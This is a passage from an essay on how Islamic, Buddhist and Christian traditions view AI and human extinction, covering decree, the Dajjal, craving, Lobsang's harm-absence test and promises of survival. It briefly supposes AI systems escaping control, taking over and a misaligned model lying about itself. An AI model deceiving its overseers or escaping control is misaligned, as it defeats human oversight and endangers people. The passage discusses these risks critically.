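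Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, is much more suspicious of AI in *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), an essay for the same Future of Life Institute series as Kalman's. He objects that anyone who asks about a good future with AI has already accepted that AI is inevitable. He thinks the Silicon Valley slogan "Accelerate or Die" makes humanity seem like a hostage negotiating the terms of its surrender.

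Chaudhary's examples come from the Qur'anic story of Moses. Pharaoh claims to be God, and his sorcerers support him by making ropes and staffs look like living snakes. Chaudhary compares them to AI engineers, who make lifeless things seem to have minds, and he thinks the illusion hides the computers and the low-paid workers behind it. While Moses is away, a man called al-Samiri persuades the people to melt down their gold to make a calf that lows, and to worship it. Chaudhary writes that companies likewise melt down humanity's art and writing to cast their models, and some people then revere what comes out.

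He concludes that people must remain free to refuse AI, individually and collectively, without suffering any disadvantage. He doesn't base this on forecasts of a takeover, and he thinks companies exaggerate what they have made. His Pharaoh is a human ruler who uses the illusion. The right to refuse helps against such a ruler, because he has less power over people who can live without his system.

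Chaudhary's principle, like a shopper's right to refuse uncertified food, would offer less protection against a system that escapes control. A country that had banned AI would still be in danger if its neighbours kept developing it. Refusal would have to be worldwide, which brings the principle close to the limits that the Canadian editors support. It is also hard to guarantee that states can refuse without disadvantage, since a government without military AI will be weaker than one that has it.

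AbuTaleb and colleagues consider total disengagement unrealistic. They want Muslim societies to build their own computing networks and models instead of depending on a few American companies. Chaudhary also fears this concentration of power. Someone worried about existential risk might prefer his answer, because more builders can speed up the AI race, though models for Arabic or Urdu speakers are a long way from superintelligence.

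### Decree, trust and the tethered camel

Sunni Muslims count belief in *qadar*, God's decree of everything that happens, good or bad, among the six articles of faith. Muslim theologians argued for centuries about how this decree leaves room for human choice. The Mu'tazilites, a rationalist school prominent in the ninth century, taught that people create their own acts, since God would otherwise be unjust to punish them. The Ash'arites, one of the most influential Sunni schools, taught that God creates every act and that people "acquire" it. Shia scholars describe a position between compulsion and complete freedom. All of them hold people responsible for what they do, so a developer cannot use the decree as an excuse by arguing that trying to stop AI from destroying humanity is pointless if God has decreed it and unnecessary if he has not.

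The second caliph, Umar, faced the question around 639, when he was travelling to Syria. *Sahih al-Bukhari 5729* relates that his commanders told him an epidemic had broken out there. He consulted two groups of the Prophet's companions, and each was divided. Some said he should not abandon the purpose he had set out for, and others said he should not lead people into an epidemic. A third group, of older men, unanimously advised him to turn back, and he did. Abu Ubayda, one of the commanders, asked whether he was running away from what God had ordained. Umar answered that they were running "from what Allah had ordained to what Allah has ordained". He said that a man who grazes his camels on the green side of a valley instead of the dry side also does so by God's decree.

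On this reasoning, precaution is part of what God decrees, so taking it shows no lack of faith. Umar acted on a report without waiting for certainty, while the people around him disagreed, and he never suggested that God would shield believers from the disease. Another companion then recalled that Muhammad had told people not to enter a land with plague, and not to flee one if they were already there. Abu Ubayda later died in the epidemic. The story is less helpful for deciding how much to give up for a precaution. Umar gave up a journey by turning back, whereas halting AI could delay medicines that would save lives.

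*Tawakkul* is trust in God, and a well-known hadith connects it with precaution. A man asks Muhammad whether he should tie his camel and trust in God, or leave it loose and trust in God. Muhammad replies, "Tie it and rely (upon Allah)." The evidence that he said this is weaker than the hadith's popularity suggests. The ninth-century collector al-Tirmidhi, whose remarks Hadith Unlocked prints, knew only one chain of reporters going back to the companion Anas, and he recorded that an earlier critic, Yahya al-Qattan, rejected the report. However, a similar report comes through another companion, and Abu Amina Elias (2023), in *Hadith on Tawakkul*, notes that the modern scholar al-Arna'ut graded it fair. The story of Umar, which is in the collection Sunnis trust most, also supports combining trust in God with precaution.

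Ordinary believers may reason differently from the caliph. Torres (2017) describes a 2014 British study in which Muslims and Christians felt little urgency about climate change, partly because they trusted God for their ultimate welfare. Researchers know less about how believers view human extinction. The anthropologist Caroline Tee is leading a study of how Muslims in Britain and France think about existential risk, which is due to run until May 2027 (Templeton Religion Trust, *Muslims, the Secular, and Existential Risk*).

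### The signs of the Hour and the Deceiver

Only God knows when the Hour will come (Qur'an 7:187). In one hadith, the angel Gabriel asks Muhammad about it, and Muhammad replies that he knows no more than the questioner. But he did describe signs that will precede it. Another hadith lists ten major signs, including the return of Jesus, the release of the destructive peoples Gog and Magog, and the sun rising in the west. A believer may infer that no machine can kill everyone before these things happen, though an AI takeover that left people alive would not contradict the list.

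The sign Muslims most often connect with AI is the Dajjal, whose name means the Deceiver. LSE (2023) describes him as a one-eyed false messiah with a ruddy face and curly hair, whom Jesus will kill at Lod, near modern Tel Aviv. In the hadiths he tells the sky to rain and it rains, and people who reject him suffer drought. He offers to raise a man's dead parents, and two devils appear in their likeness.

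Jordão, in *The Dajjal Will Need Artificial Intelligence*, argues that technology could produce all of this. AI could find a region's weak points for someone using the weather as a weapon, and it could imitate dead parents from their traces on social media. Jordão thinks people worry too much about AI going rogue and too little about AI helping one man who wants to rule the world. The second fear is reasonable without any prophecy, and Leo and others share it. But the essay is a poor reading of the hadith. Jordão relies on rumours about secret weather weapons. He also claims that the Dajjal will have a "floating nail" in front of his eye, and compares the nail to Google's computerised glasses, but the hadith he quotes describes a floating grape.

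The scholar Khizr Hayat gave a more careful answer in *The Relationship Between Dajjal and Modern Technology*. Asked whether the Dajjal would use AI, he replied that the hadiths establish the Dajjal's extraordinary powers but leave it uncertain whether God will grant them as miracles or through physical means. Theologians disagreed about the nature of these powers long before computers. The Mu'tazilite theologian al-Jubba'i held that the Dajjal's feats would be illusions, because people could not trust the prophets' miracles if a liar could perform real ones. Qadi Iyad, a twelfth-century judge, defended the usual Sunni view that the Dajjal is a particular man to whom God will give real power as a test. Jordão's account, in which the Dajjal uses holograms, is closer to al-Jubba'i's view.

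Other Muslims treat the Dajjal as a system as well as a man. The preacher Imran Hosein has linked him to the successive power of Britain, the United States and Israel. *Charting the End Times* (Totozani, 2026) associates Hosein with a return of Islamic eschatology. Critics answer that the hadiths describe a particular person, including his face, his hair and where he will die. An interpretation broad enough to include both three states and a chatbot could also include nearly anything else.

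Haya Ahmad, a student of medicine and Islamic studies, tries to draw a lesson about AI from the Dajjal without equating the two. In MuslimMatters' *AI And The Dajjal Consciousness* (2025), she insists that the Dajjal will take only the form described in the texts, but fears that convincing fakes make people more receptive to his tricks. Her example is an AI-altered video of Abdur Rahman al-Sudais, a leading cleric at the Grand Mosque in Mecca, which kept causing confusion after the authorities had exposed it. One reader still objected that the dangers of AI should not be extended to the Dajjal, about whom Muslims should learn from scholars. Ahmad recommends patience and study with qualified teachers, which would help a Muslim recognise a forged sermon but would not stop a company from training a system that nobody can control.

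## Buddhist thought on craving, intention and a world without a creator

Even when they disagree about AI, Christians, Jews and Muslims share a belief that God made the world and governs it, which Buddhists do not hold. In the Brahmajala Sutta, one of his discourses (suttas), the Buddha tells a story about how belief in a creator could begin. After a world has collapsed and started to form again, one long-lived being finds himself alone in an empty heaven and wishes for company. When others happen to arrive, he concludes that he created them, and they believe him because he was there first. Buddhists traditionally accept that there are many gods, but these gods eventually die, and none of them directs history.

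Because Buddhism has no creator God, Buddhists cannot answer Christiano's forecast with a divine promise to preserve humanity, and they do not need to explain why a good God would permit a catastrophe. Pure Land Buddhists do rely on help from beyond this world. They trust Amitabha, a buddha who vowed that those who call on him would be reborn in his paradise, but he did not vow to keep the human species alive. Buddhists also need different grounds for objecting to reckless development. Mattera complained that executives were making a decision that belongs to God, whereas a Buddhist would point to the suffering they may cause and the state of mind in which they risk it.

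### Causes, intentions and the three poisons

Dependent origination is the teaching that everything arises from causes and conditions, and ceases when they cease. The Buddha applied it mainly to suffering. The usual list of twelve links begins with ignorance. Later, contact with the world produces feeling, feeling produces craving, craving becomes clinging, and clinging leads to another birth, followed by ageing and death. Buddhist teachers often advise people to break the chain at the point where feeling turns into craving.

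Under the Buddhist doctrine of dependent origination, an AI catastrophe would depend on investors, computer chips, customers and rivals who fear one another, so it would be neither fated nor a matter of chance. People could prevent it by removing enough of those conditions. Executives who call superintelligence inevitable ignore this. But a government could not learn from the doctrine which condition would be easiest to remove.

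Karma means action, and the Buddha identified it with intention. What people do, say and think on purpose shapes what they become and what happens to them, in this life and later ones. Harmful intentions grow from greed, hatred and delusion, which Buddhists call the three poisons. All three appear in the AI race. An essay in the American Buddhist magazine Tricycle blames the technology's harms partly on "extractive economic interests" and "adolescent drive". Hatred, or the fear that feeds it, drives the competition for autonomous weapons, and a company that trusts itself to control a system it does not understand may be deluded.

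Like Dan Wells's account of sin, the three poisons are better at explaining why people race than why a model goes wrong. But Buddhists also treat ignorance as a cause of harm, which helps explain the second problem. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient dialogue between a king and a monk, the king assumes that a person who does wrong unknowingly deserves less blame. The monk Nagasena replies that someone who picks up a red-hot iron ball without knowing it is hot gets a worse burn than someone who knows. A developer who has not tried to find out what a model might do is in a similar position, except that other people would also be harmed.

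When a wanderer named Sivaka asked the Buddha whether everything a person feels results from past deeds, the Buddha said no, and listed illness, changes in the weather and assault among the other causes of pain. A Buddhist therefore need not believe that the victims of an AI disaster earned their suffering through past deeds.

### Peter Hershock's fear of effortless satisfaction

Peter Hershock, a philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, wrote *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025) for the Future of Life Institute's series on religion and AI. He accepts that AI could help to end hunger and give everyone healthcare. He describes the alignment problem as making systems deliver what designers and users want. He distinguishes this from the "alignment predicament", which is that human values conflict and AI systems amplify whatever values people bring to them. Solving the alignment problem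 could therefore make the predicament worse.

Hershock argues that when an online platform captures people's attention, it also collects data on what matters to them. AI systems use the data to predict what people will want and then to shape it, and the more people respond, the better the predictions become. Hershock calls the result "algorithmically reinforced craving". Nobody is forced to do anything, but in his view people who cannot direct their own attention cannot freely form intentions, and without free intentions, choice is no longer clearly different from compulsion. Since karma is intention, people would lose the means of changing their lives. Buddhist practice begins with the effort to control attention, so Hershock distrusts the promise of "nearly effortless satisfaction and frictionless choice".

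Traditional cosmology contains a similar warning. The gods live so pleasantly that they seldom feel any need to practise, and when their good karma runs out they are reborn into worse lives. By that standard, a world in which machines satisfied every wish could be a disaster even if everyone in it were alive and happy.

Hershock classes this danger as an existential risk but does not discuss a takeover or extinction. His scenario would meet the second half of Bostrom's definition only if the loss were permanent, and he does not show that it would be. People have recovered from addictions and regulated the companies that profited from them. He thinks the damage could arrive within one or two decades, much faster than climate change. He compares the two because people caused climate change through feedback loops they did not understand. The comparison applies just as well to AI systems that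 help build their successors, a feedback loop he does not mention.

He wants technology to strengthen people's concentration and skills instead of replacing them. He also wants many ethical traditions to contribute to one another, like the species in an ecosystem, instead of a single global code. These measures might protect people from addictive products, but they would do little about a model that escapes from a laboratory. Governments would need at least a few shared rules to deal with that.

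### The craving for annihilation

Bhikkhu Sujato, an Australian monk who translates early Buddhist texts, harshly criticizes the people who build AI. The Buddha taught that suffering comes from craving for sensual pleasure, for continued existence and for non-existence. In *here's a picture i drew*, Sujato sees the craving for non-existence in AI enthusiasts who consider human life inefficient and want to remake the world in steel and silicon. He had opened a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil at random and read that the human body is inefficient because it results from millions of years of evolutionary dead ends.

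Sujato repeated the charge in 2026, in a reply to *Magnifica Humanitas*. He wrote that people in AI are obsessed with building a technology that will annihilate humanity and replace it with a machine, and that Pope Leo alluded to this only vaguely when he discussed transhumanism. Transformer and Häggström had also criticised Leo for neglecting the danger, but they wanted him to take superintelligence seriously as a technical possibility, whereas Sujato thinks the ambition is wicked whether or not it can succeed. Leo pleads for moderation, but Sujato wants "the overturning of the tables", a phrase that recalls Jesus driving the money changers from the Temple.

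His diagnosis fits people who openly hope that machines will succeed humanity. Most developers say they want to cure diseases or get ahead of a less careful rival, so it fits them badly. Greed or delusion would explain their conduct more simply. A sentence from a book opened at random is also weak evidence about an industry. But the term is still useful because it gives Buddhists grounds to reject anyone who would welcome extinction as a release.

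Members of the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE), a small monastery in Vermont, have tried to act on the idea that AI risk begins in the mind. Its leader, Soryu Forall, went viral after warning that AI threatens human consciousness, according to LiFO's *Μια σέχτα στην Αμερική θέλει να σώσει την ανθρωπότητα από το AI* (2026), a Greek article whose title calls the group a sect. In *The Case for MAPLE* (2026), Trinley Goldenberg, who has lived there for more than five years, argues that people keep creating existential risks because of a bias in the mind, which rational argument has not cured but monastic training can. Goldenberg was answering Kyle Hubbard, who had criticised MAPLE as a "high-control group".

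Even if Goldenberg is right about the bias, the monastery's training takes years and reaches few people, while Christiano fears an AI takeover within three years. The monastery would have to change the minds of the people who run the leading companies, and those executives, however wise, would still need engineers who knew how to give a model the right goals.

### The Dalai Lama, and a monk's rule for AI

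In March 2026 a delegation from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI met the Dalai Lama in Dharamsala, India, and asked him how AI could serve humanity. He replied that AI systems may have many functions but ultimately depend on the human mind. However sophisticated they become, he said, "they cannot keep up with the pace of the human mind". He added that his own thoughts were changing moment by moment. This is understood to be his first public statement on AI ethics, according to the institute's *Insights on the ethics of AI from Dr Caroline Green's trip*. In the podcast *Civic AI* (2026), Caroline Green, the institute's director of research, recalls that the meeting was very short and that his office approved the English translation.

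The Dalai Lama's remark is weak as a forecast of what machines can do, since AI already works faster than people at many mental tasks. It makes more sense as a Buddhist description of the mind as a stream of momentary experiences that no calculation reproduces. He was not asked about catastrophe and did not mention it, so the remark leaves open whether a machine without such a mind could still be dangerous.

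His former translator Thupten Jinpa had come closer to the subject in October 2025, when he opened a three-day meeting of scientists and Buddhist scholars on AI in Dharamsala. According to *Mind & Life Dialogue XXXIX* (2025), he said that humanity's future was at stake and that loud voices should not control the debate. He also admitted he could not be sure what was real and what was hype.

Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, a Tibetan monk who teaches science to other monastics, spoke at the same meeting. ("Geshe" is the title of a monk who has completed the highest course of monastic study.) The following spring he told Green in *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI* (2026) that AI had mostly frightened him until he heard about small systems designed for particular communities. He said that AI built for gain and power could be "catastrophic". He seems to have had in mind young people who depend on it and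 stop growing, because he then said that human growth must come from inner exercise. He repeated a comparison by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in which a robot sent to the gym can lift heavier weights but its owner's muscles will waste away.

Geshe Lobsang Monlam taught himself computer science and leads a team that makes translation software and fonts for Tibetan. At the Civic AI Conference, which Green and Tang hosted in Oxford on 25 March 2026, he proposed a much stricter test. Drake and Green report in *Faith meets code* that he wanted an AI system to do nothing until it had shown "the absence of harm through non-observation of negative causes".

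The phrase comes from Buddhist logic. Dharmakirti, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, asked when people may infer that something is absent because they do not observe it. If they see no pot on the floor of a well-lit room, they may conclude that none is there, but they may not conclude the same about a ghost, which might be invisible. They may also infer that an effect is absent because its cause is absent, as when there is no smoke because there is no fire. Lobsang's rule applies this last kind of reasoning to harm, and it works only if someone looking for the causes of harm could see them.

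A model's goals are more like the ghost than the pot, because researchers can read only part of what happens inside a model. A clean test result therefore does not prove that it has no dangerous goals, and under Lobsang's rule such a model should not act at all. A company could object that nobody can prove translation software harmless either, including the software that Lobsang's own team makes. The rule would be more workable if it required stronger proof for systems that could do more harm. Outsiders would also have to check the proof, since a misaligned system might lie about itself.

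Green, who is not a Buddhist, wants small systems for specific purposes instead of what she calls a "super-intelligent, almighty" one. If the world followed her advice, it would largely avoid the danger Christiano describes, but a single company that ignored it could bring the danger back.

### Decline, slaughter and renewal

Buddhists expect the world to end repeatedly. In the early discourses, a world forms, lasts for an immense time and collapses, and then another forms. The Buddha describes a future in which more suns appear one by one, until the seventh burns up the earth. After a world collapses, most of its beings live in a heaven of light, and when it forms again some return and gradually become human. Humanity's absence would then be temporary, whereas Bostrom's definition of existential risk requires a permanent loss.

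The Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta, one of the Buddha's long discourses in the *Dīgha Nikāya*, describes a decline within one such world. It begins with good kings whose subjects live for 80,000 years. One of their successors fails to give money to the poor, and poverty leads to theft. When the king begins to execute thieves, they arm themselves and kill the people they rob. Lying and other vices follow, and lifespans shrink until people live for only ten years and no longer have a word for "skilful", meaning morally good.

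A "sword-interval" of seven days follows, in which people hunt one another like game. A few hide in the wilderness and, when they come out, resolve to stop killing. As their conduct improves, their descendants live longer, until lifespans again reach 80,000 years. In the translation *The Wheel-turning Emperor*, the next Buddha, Metteyya, then appears with thousands of monks.

Some Buddhists may take comfort from this prophecy, because there must still be human beings for Metteyya to teach. Some Muslims may take similar comfort from the signs that must precede the Hour. But nobody in the Buddhist story guarantees the outcome. The renewal depends on people who hid in the wilderness during the slaughter and then decided to behave differently, and an AI system that controlled the whole earth might leave people nowhere to hide.

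The decline also starts with a bad policy. Tan (2008), in *Cakka,vatti Sīha,nāda Sutta*, reads the story as a mythical account of kingship and how closely good government depends on virtue. This reading makes it a warning to rulers who ignore a small injustice until it has become a general slaughter, and the story does not justify treating the slaughter as normal.

Another tradition of decline concerns the Buddha's teaching, the Dharma. East Asian Buddhists divided the time after his death into ages of the true Dharma, the semblance Dharma and the final Dharma, when people can no longer follow the teaching properly. Many Japanese Buddhists believed that the last age had begun in 1052. Some, including the founders of the main Japanese Pure Land schools, concluded that people could no longer save themselves and had to rely on the Buddha Amitabha. Others, such as the thirteenth-century Zen master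 Dogen, insisted that people could still practise and awaken. A Buddhist who extended the Pure Land founders' doubts about human effort to politics might give up on regulating AI.

The final Dharma is the end of a teaching, which human beings would survive. Sujato connects it with AI through an early discourse in which the Buddha says that the true teaching disappears when a counterfeit appears, just as counterfeit gold drives out real gold. For Sujato, machine-generated text is counterfeit meaning, and a better imitation does more damage. This reason for keeping AI out of scripture would hold even if AI threatened nobody's life.

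A Buddhist who believes in endless cycles and reflects that everything passes may feel less alarm about extinction than someone who thinks humanity has only one chance. But impermanence need not weaken the case for preventing extinction, just as doctors still treat patients who will eventually die. The Buddha drew a practical lesson from impermanence. According to tradition, his last words were that all conditioned things pass away and that his followers should strive with diligence.

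### If suffering is the problem, would extinction be bad?

The Buddha taught that birth, ageing, sickness and death are suffering, and that a person who reaches nirvana will not be born again. Someone could infer that a painless end to humanity would give everyone at once what monks and nuns spend their lives pursuing.

Traditional Buddhists reject the inference because they believe death does not end suffering. The sutra *The Limits of Life* presupposes that rebirth in any realm results from past actions, according to 84000, a project that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon. On this view, if every human died tonight, the same streams of consciousness would continue as animals, ghosts, gods or the inhabitants of other worlds, with their craving intact.

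They would also have lost a rare chance to seek liberation. The Buddha compared the chance of being born human to that of a blind turtle, surfacing once a century in a vast ocean, putting its head through the hole in a drifting yoke. In Buddhist thought, human life is valuable because it contains enough pain to make people seek a way out and enough freedom to follow one. Animals lack the understanding to do this, and the gods are too comfortable to try. Human extinction would end the best opportunity for liberation, at least on this earth, and machines that replaced people would not restore it unless they could feel. Sujato ends a prayer by saying that it is "those who feel who seek liberation".

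The argument from the rarity of human birth may be weaker for Mahayana Buddhists, who include most Buddhists in East Asia and Tibet, because they believe in countless other worlds. If some of those worlds have human inhabitants, beings could still be born human and reach awakening there after humans on Earth died out. Buddhists who do not believe in rebirth cannot use this form of the argument, so it is harder for them to reject the inference that extinction would be good because it would end suffering.

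They still have the principle of non-harming, which does not depend on rebirth. The first precept for all Buddhists is not to kill, and a story in the monastic code shows that the Buddha did not regard killing people as a way to free them from suffering. Some monks who had been meditating on the foulness of the body came to loathe their own lives. They killed themselves and one another, and asked a man named Migalandika to kill them too. When he began to feel remorse, a spirit allied with Mara, the tempter, praised him for carrying people across to the other side, so he killed many more. The Buddha then ruled that a monk who takes a human life must leave the order for good, and he later extended the rule to any monk who persuades a person that death would be better than life.

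The precept clearly condemns anyone who would cause extinction deliberately. Accidents are harder to judge, because the monastic rule applies to intentional killing, and a company that risks everyone's life does not intend anyone to die. Nagasena's answer about the iron ball is more relevant to such a company than the rule is.

The bodhisattva vow gives a positive reason to prevent extinction. A bodhisattva is someone who aims to become a buddha to free all beings. Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, prayed to remain for as long as space and living beings last, to drive away the world's misery. The Dalai Lama told the scientists in Dharamsala that he cultivates this intention every morning. A person who has taken the vow cannot be indifferent to the death of billions, or leave others to deal with it because the world is impermanent. But the vow covers all beings, not only humans, so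 it also forbids saving humanity by means that would cause much greater suffering to other beings.

If humanity ended because everyone freely attained nirvana and nobody was born again, a Buddhist would have nothing to regret. A wanderer named Uttiya once asked the Buddha whether the whole world would be liberated, or half of it, or a third, and the Buddha did not answer. An AI takeover would be very different, because it would kill people or rule them while they were still full of craving and fear.

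## Could God allow humanity to destroy itself?

The Buddhist prophecies of decline do not guarantee humanity's survival. Many Christians think God has guaranteed it, and Jews and Muslims can point to promises in their own scriptures. If God has promised that humanity will not die out, then Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is wrong, however recklessly companies behave. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* did not respond to this belief, but Stefan Riedener and Peter Wygnanski, a Catholic priest, had already tried to.

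### The argument from Christ's return

Wygnanski, a former electronic engineer, was studying for a doctorate in theology at Durham University when he posted *Called to Share the Father’s Love for Humanity’s Future* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. He asked Catholics to accept that humanity might end by its own doing. A reader who had grown up Catholic and left the faith replied with what is probably the best argument that a Christian cannot accept this:

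1. Christ will return to judge the living and the dead.
2. He cannot judge the living unless some human beings are alive when he returns.
3. Therefore humanity cannot die out before he returns.

The first step comes from the Apostles' Creed and the Nicene Creed, which most churches share. For the second, the reader cited Paul, who tells the Thessalonians that people "who are alive, who are left" will meet Christ in the air together with the risen dead. The reader also cited Jesus's promise that the gates of Hades, the realm of the dead, will not prevail against his church. If the church had no living members, Hades would seem to have prevailed. A Christian could not simply drop the first step either, because the return of Christ is central to the faith, as are the atonement and the resurrection.

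A believer might conclude from this that humanity is safe. The reader, an atheist, concluded instead that Christians cannot consistently worry about extinction. In the reader's opinion, the idea of human extinction arose only after Western thinkers had stopped believing in providence.

Most believers hold a looser version of this belief. In *Will Humanity Face Extinction?*, an essayist for the Christian website Christ and Pop Culture describes reading a profile of Nick Bostrom, which explained how a superintelligence might tear the earth apart to build solar panels. The essayist admits to not getting very worked up about such things, because "I simply assume Christ is going to return" first, and guesses that most Christians, whatever their view of the millennium, would agree that Christ will come before things get really bad. This makes the essayist uneasy, though, and the essay quotes Jean-Jacques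 Rousseau's complaint that Christians do their duty with profound indifference to whether it succeeds. One reader commented that in Jesus's parables the absent master demands an account when he comes back.

The looser version promises much more than the creeds do, and history is evidence against it. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in about five years, and conquest and imported disease killed most of the population of the Americas. Christ did not return before either disaster. A Christian who answers that some people survived both keeps only the three steps and gives up the hope of rescue before things get really bad.

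### How much the promise covers

If the first two steps are true, the third follows, but it rules out only human extinction before Christ's return. AI could still kill nearly everyone before Christ returned. If one million of eight billion people survived, more than 99.98% of humanity would be dead, but there would still be living people to judge.

Matthew 24 may contain the clearest promise of rescue in the Gospels. Jesus describes a time of suffering so great that nobody would survive if God did not cut it short for the sake of his chosen people. Believers can reasonably take comfort from this, but the rescue comes late, when the disaster is already under way.

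The promise is even less help against a permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who lived under the control of an AI system until the end of history would still be alive for Christ to judge. The Bible does not suggest that God always prevents long subjection. In Genesis 15, he tells Abraham that his descendants will be slaves in a foreign land for four hundred years. He also promises to free them, so a Christian might hope that AI rule would end too, but generations of Israelites died in slavery first.

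Some Christians could also question the second step. Augustine, in his handbook of Christian doctrine, the *Enchiridion*, allowed two readings of "the living and the dead". The phrase may mean people still alive at Christ's return and people who have died, or it may mean the righteous and the unrighteous. The second reading doesn't require anyone to be alive when Christ returns. Paul's words to the Thessalonians are harder to read this way. But he seems to have expected Christ to return within the lifetime of some of his contemporaries, so he was probably thinking of people he knew rather than predicting who would be alive thousands of years later. Most Christians have nevertheless taken "the living" literally, and for them the second step holds.

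### The covenant with Noah

After the flood, God says that seedtime and harvest, summer and winter will not cease as long as the earth endures (Genesis 8:22). He then makes a covenant with Noah, his descendants and every living creature, and promises that no flood will ever again destroy all life (9:11). Christians sometimes apply these verses to modern dangers. In 2009 John Shimkus, a Republican congressman from Illinois, read from Genesis 8 at a hearing on climate change and concluded that man would not destroy the earth.

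The verses do not support that conclusion. The promise about the seasons lasts only "as long as the earth endures", and summer would still follow winter on a planet without people. The second promise covers only floods. Most importantly, God is promising to limit his own actions, not to stop people from killing everyone. Just before making the covenant, he also says that he will demand an account of every human life from whoever takes it, which makes people responsible for the killing they do.

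The rabbis of the Talmud considered what happens when somebody tries to exploit God's promise never to bring another flood. In *Sotah 11*, Pharaoh's advisers want to kill the Israelites without suffering the same fate. They reject fire and the sword, because Isaiah says God punishes with both, and choose to drown the Israelites' babies, because of the promise. The rabbis give two explanations of the advisers' mistake. One is that God swore not to flood the whole world but could still flood a single nation. The other is that God would not bring a flood on the Egyptians, but "they would go and fall into it", as Pharaoh's army does when it follows the Israelites into the sea.

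The second explanation comes close to describing an end that humans bring on themselves, since God keeps his oath and the Egyptians drown because of where they chose to go. A developer who relied on God's promises to limit the damage from a reckless project would be making the advisers' mistake. But the Egyptians were only one people, so the rabbis did not say that God would let all of humanity destroy itself.

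A passage in another tractate, Zevachim, widens the oath. In the translation on Sefaria, the kings of the nations hear a terrible noise as God gives the Torah at Sinai, and they ask the prophet Balaam whether another flood is coming. He reminds them of the oath. When they suggest that God might use fire instead, Balaam answers that God has sworn not to destroy all flesh by any means. This would rule out any extinction caused by God, but like the verses in Genesis it binds only God. In Ecclesiastes Rabbah, a later collection of commentary, God shows Adam the trees of Eden and warns him not to ruin the world, because nobody will come after him to repair it.

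### A return without a fixed date

Wygnanski grants that the Bible encourages trust, since Jesus tells his followers not to worry about tomorrow. He thinks trust was a sensible attitude to humanity's future while no generation could do much to affect it. That changed on 16 July 1945, when American scientists tested the first atomic bomb. Humanity now has what the philosopher Günther Anders called the *potestas annihilationis*, the power to annihilate. In *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, Wygnanski argues that this power was unthinkable while Christian doctrine was forming, so Christians never needed to examine their assumption that humanity would last until an appointed end.

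He wants doctrine to develop in the sense that the nineteenth-century cardinal John Henry Newman made famous, with the Church drawing new conclusions from unchanged principles. He finds a precedent in the Gospel of Luke, where Jesus first sends his disciples out with no bag or money and later, when their mission has become more dangerous, tells them to take both.

Nobody before 1945 had the means to destroy humanity. But early Christians could imagine everyone dying, because Matthew 24 describes it as a real prospect that God will prevent. What is new is that people might cause it, perhaps by accident.

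Wygnanski also questions whether the end has an appointed time. He relies on *When the Son of Man Didn't Come*, a 2016 book in which Christopher Hays and four colleagues address an old problem: Jesus apparently said he would return within a generation, and he did not. They answer that many biblical prophecies are conditional. In Jeremiah 18, God compares himself to a potter who can reshape his clay, and says he may withdraw a threat if a nation repents, or a blessing if it turns to evil. When Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall, its people repent and God spares them. Hays and his colleagues argue that God has likewise delayed Christ's return to give people time to repent, and that people can bring it nearer. The Second Letter of Peter tells its readers to wait for the day of God and hasten it.

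Some early Christians also thought the date of the end could change. Justin Martyr wrote in the second century that God was delaying the destruction of the world because of the Christians in it. Tertullian, a generation or so later, wrote in one work that Christians prayed for the end to be delayed, and argued in another that they should pray for it to come sooner.

*The Veracity of Prophecy and Christ's Knowledge* (2016), an article in a Dominican journal, argues that Hays and his colleagues tend to confuse a prophecy's truth with its success. Jonah's warning succeeded because Nineveh repented, but it is not obvious in what sense it was true. The article draws on Thomas Aquinas, who held that some prophecies reveal what will actually happen, while others, like Jonah's, reveal only where present causes are leading.

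Whether God could allow human extinction depends on which kind of prophecy the creeds contain. If "he will come again to judge the living and the dead" states what will happen, human conduct may change the date of Christ's return but cannot prevent it. Hays and his colleagues argue that the date can move, but they still expect Christ to return, whereas Wygnanski needs the possibility that humanity will not be there for it. A movable date may even support the opposite view, since God could choose a date before humanity dies out.

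Wygnanski partly concedes this. He writes that Hays makes the end depend on humanity's success in doing God's will, not on its failure, and he objects to treating the end as "history's safety net" for man-made disasters. He asks what grounds believers have for presuming that Christ would return just in time. His question is a good rebuke to anyone who plans on being rescued, but the reader on the forum had an answer to it in the creeds and Paul.

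### Can a whole species fail?

Wygnanski compares humanity to a young person who has a calling from God and the ability to waste it. Christians have long believed that individuals can fail to become what God hopes they will be. In the comments, he suggested that a species might fail in the same way, and observed that people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the street.

The reader replied that the two cases differ. The Bible says that some individuals will be lost, so theologians must explain how that can happen although God wants to save everyone. It does not say that humanity may die out before Christ returns. Christians also believe that a declaration by God, unlike a hope, cannot fail. This seems right, so the comparison with individuals does not defeat the three-step argument.

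Another commenter gave a better reply, accepting the argument's conclusion but pointing out that even someone who is certain of success has to work for it. The commenter had been certain of finishing the comment, for example, but still had to write it. In the same way, if God has promised that humanity will survive, the promise may come true because people stop a dangerous project.

Acts 27 describes a very similar case. Paul is a prisoner on a ship caught in a storm, and he tells everyone that an angel has promised that none of them will die. The sailors then try to slip away in the ship's boat. Paul warns the centurion that the others cannot survive unless the sailors stay, and the soldiers cut the boat loose. The ship is lost, but all 276 people reach the shore. Although Paul believed the promise, he still acted as if lives depended on keeping the crew.

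The first reader objected that such replies make survival entirely a human achievement, whereas Christians believe that God acts in the world at every moment. If everyone died before Christ returned, God as well as human beings would have acted differently from what Christians expect. The story of Paul answers this objection, because God kept his promise through the soldiers. A believer cannot know whether God intends to save humanity by a miracle or through engineers and regulators, so the promise does not excuse engineers and regulators from their work. Muslims who tell people to tie the camel and trust in God reason similarly.

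### Red lights and due care

Riedener uses road safety to argue that trust in God is no reason to neglect the risk of extinction. Aquinas's God knows everything, can do anything that is possible and loves everything that exists, so someone might infer that he will not let humanity go extinct, or that if he does, it will be for the best. The same reasoning would apply to car accidents, yet Christian drivers stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everybody else. Riedener accepts that they may feel a certain serenity, because they may believe that whatever happens has its place in God's plan, but he does not think they can infer that an accident is unlikely.

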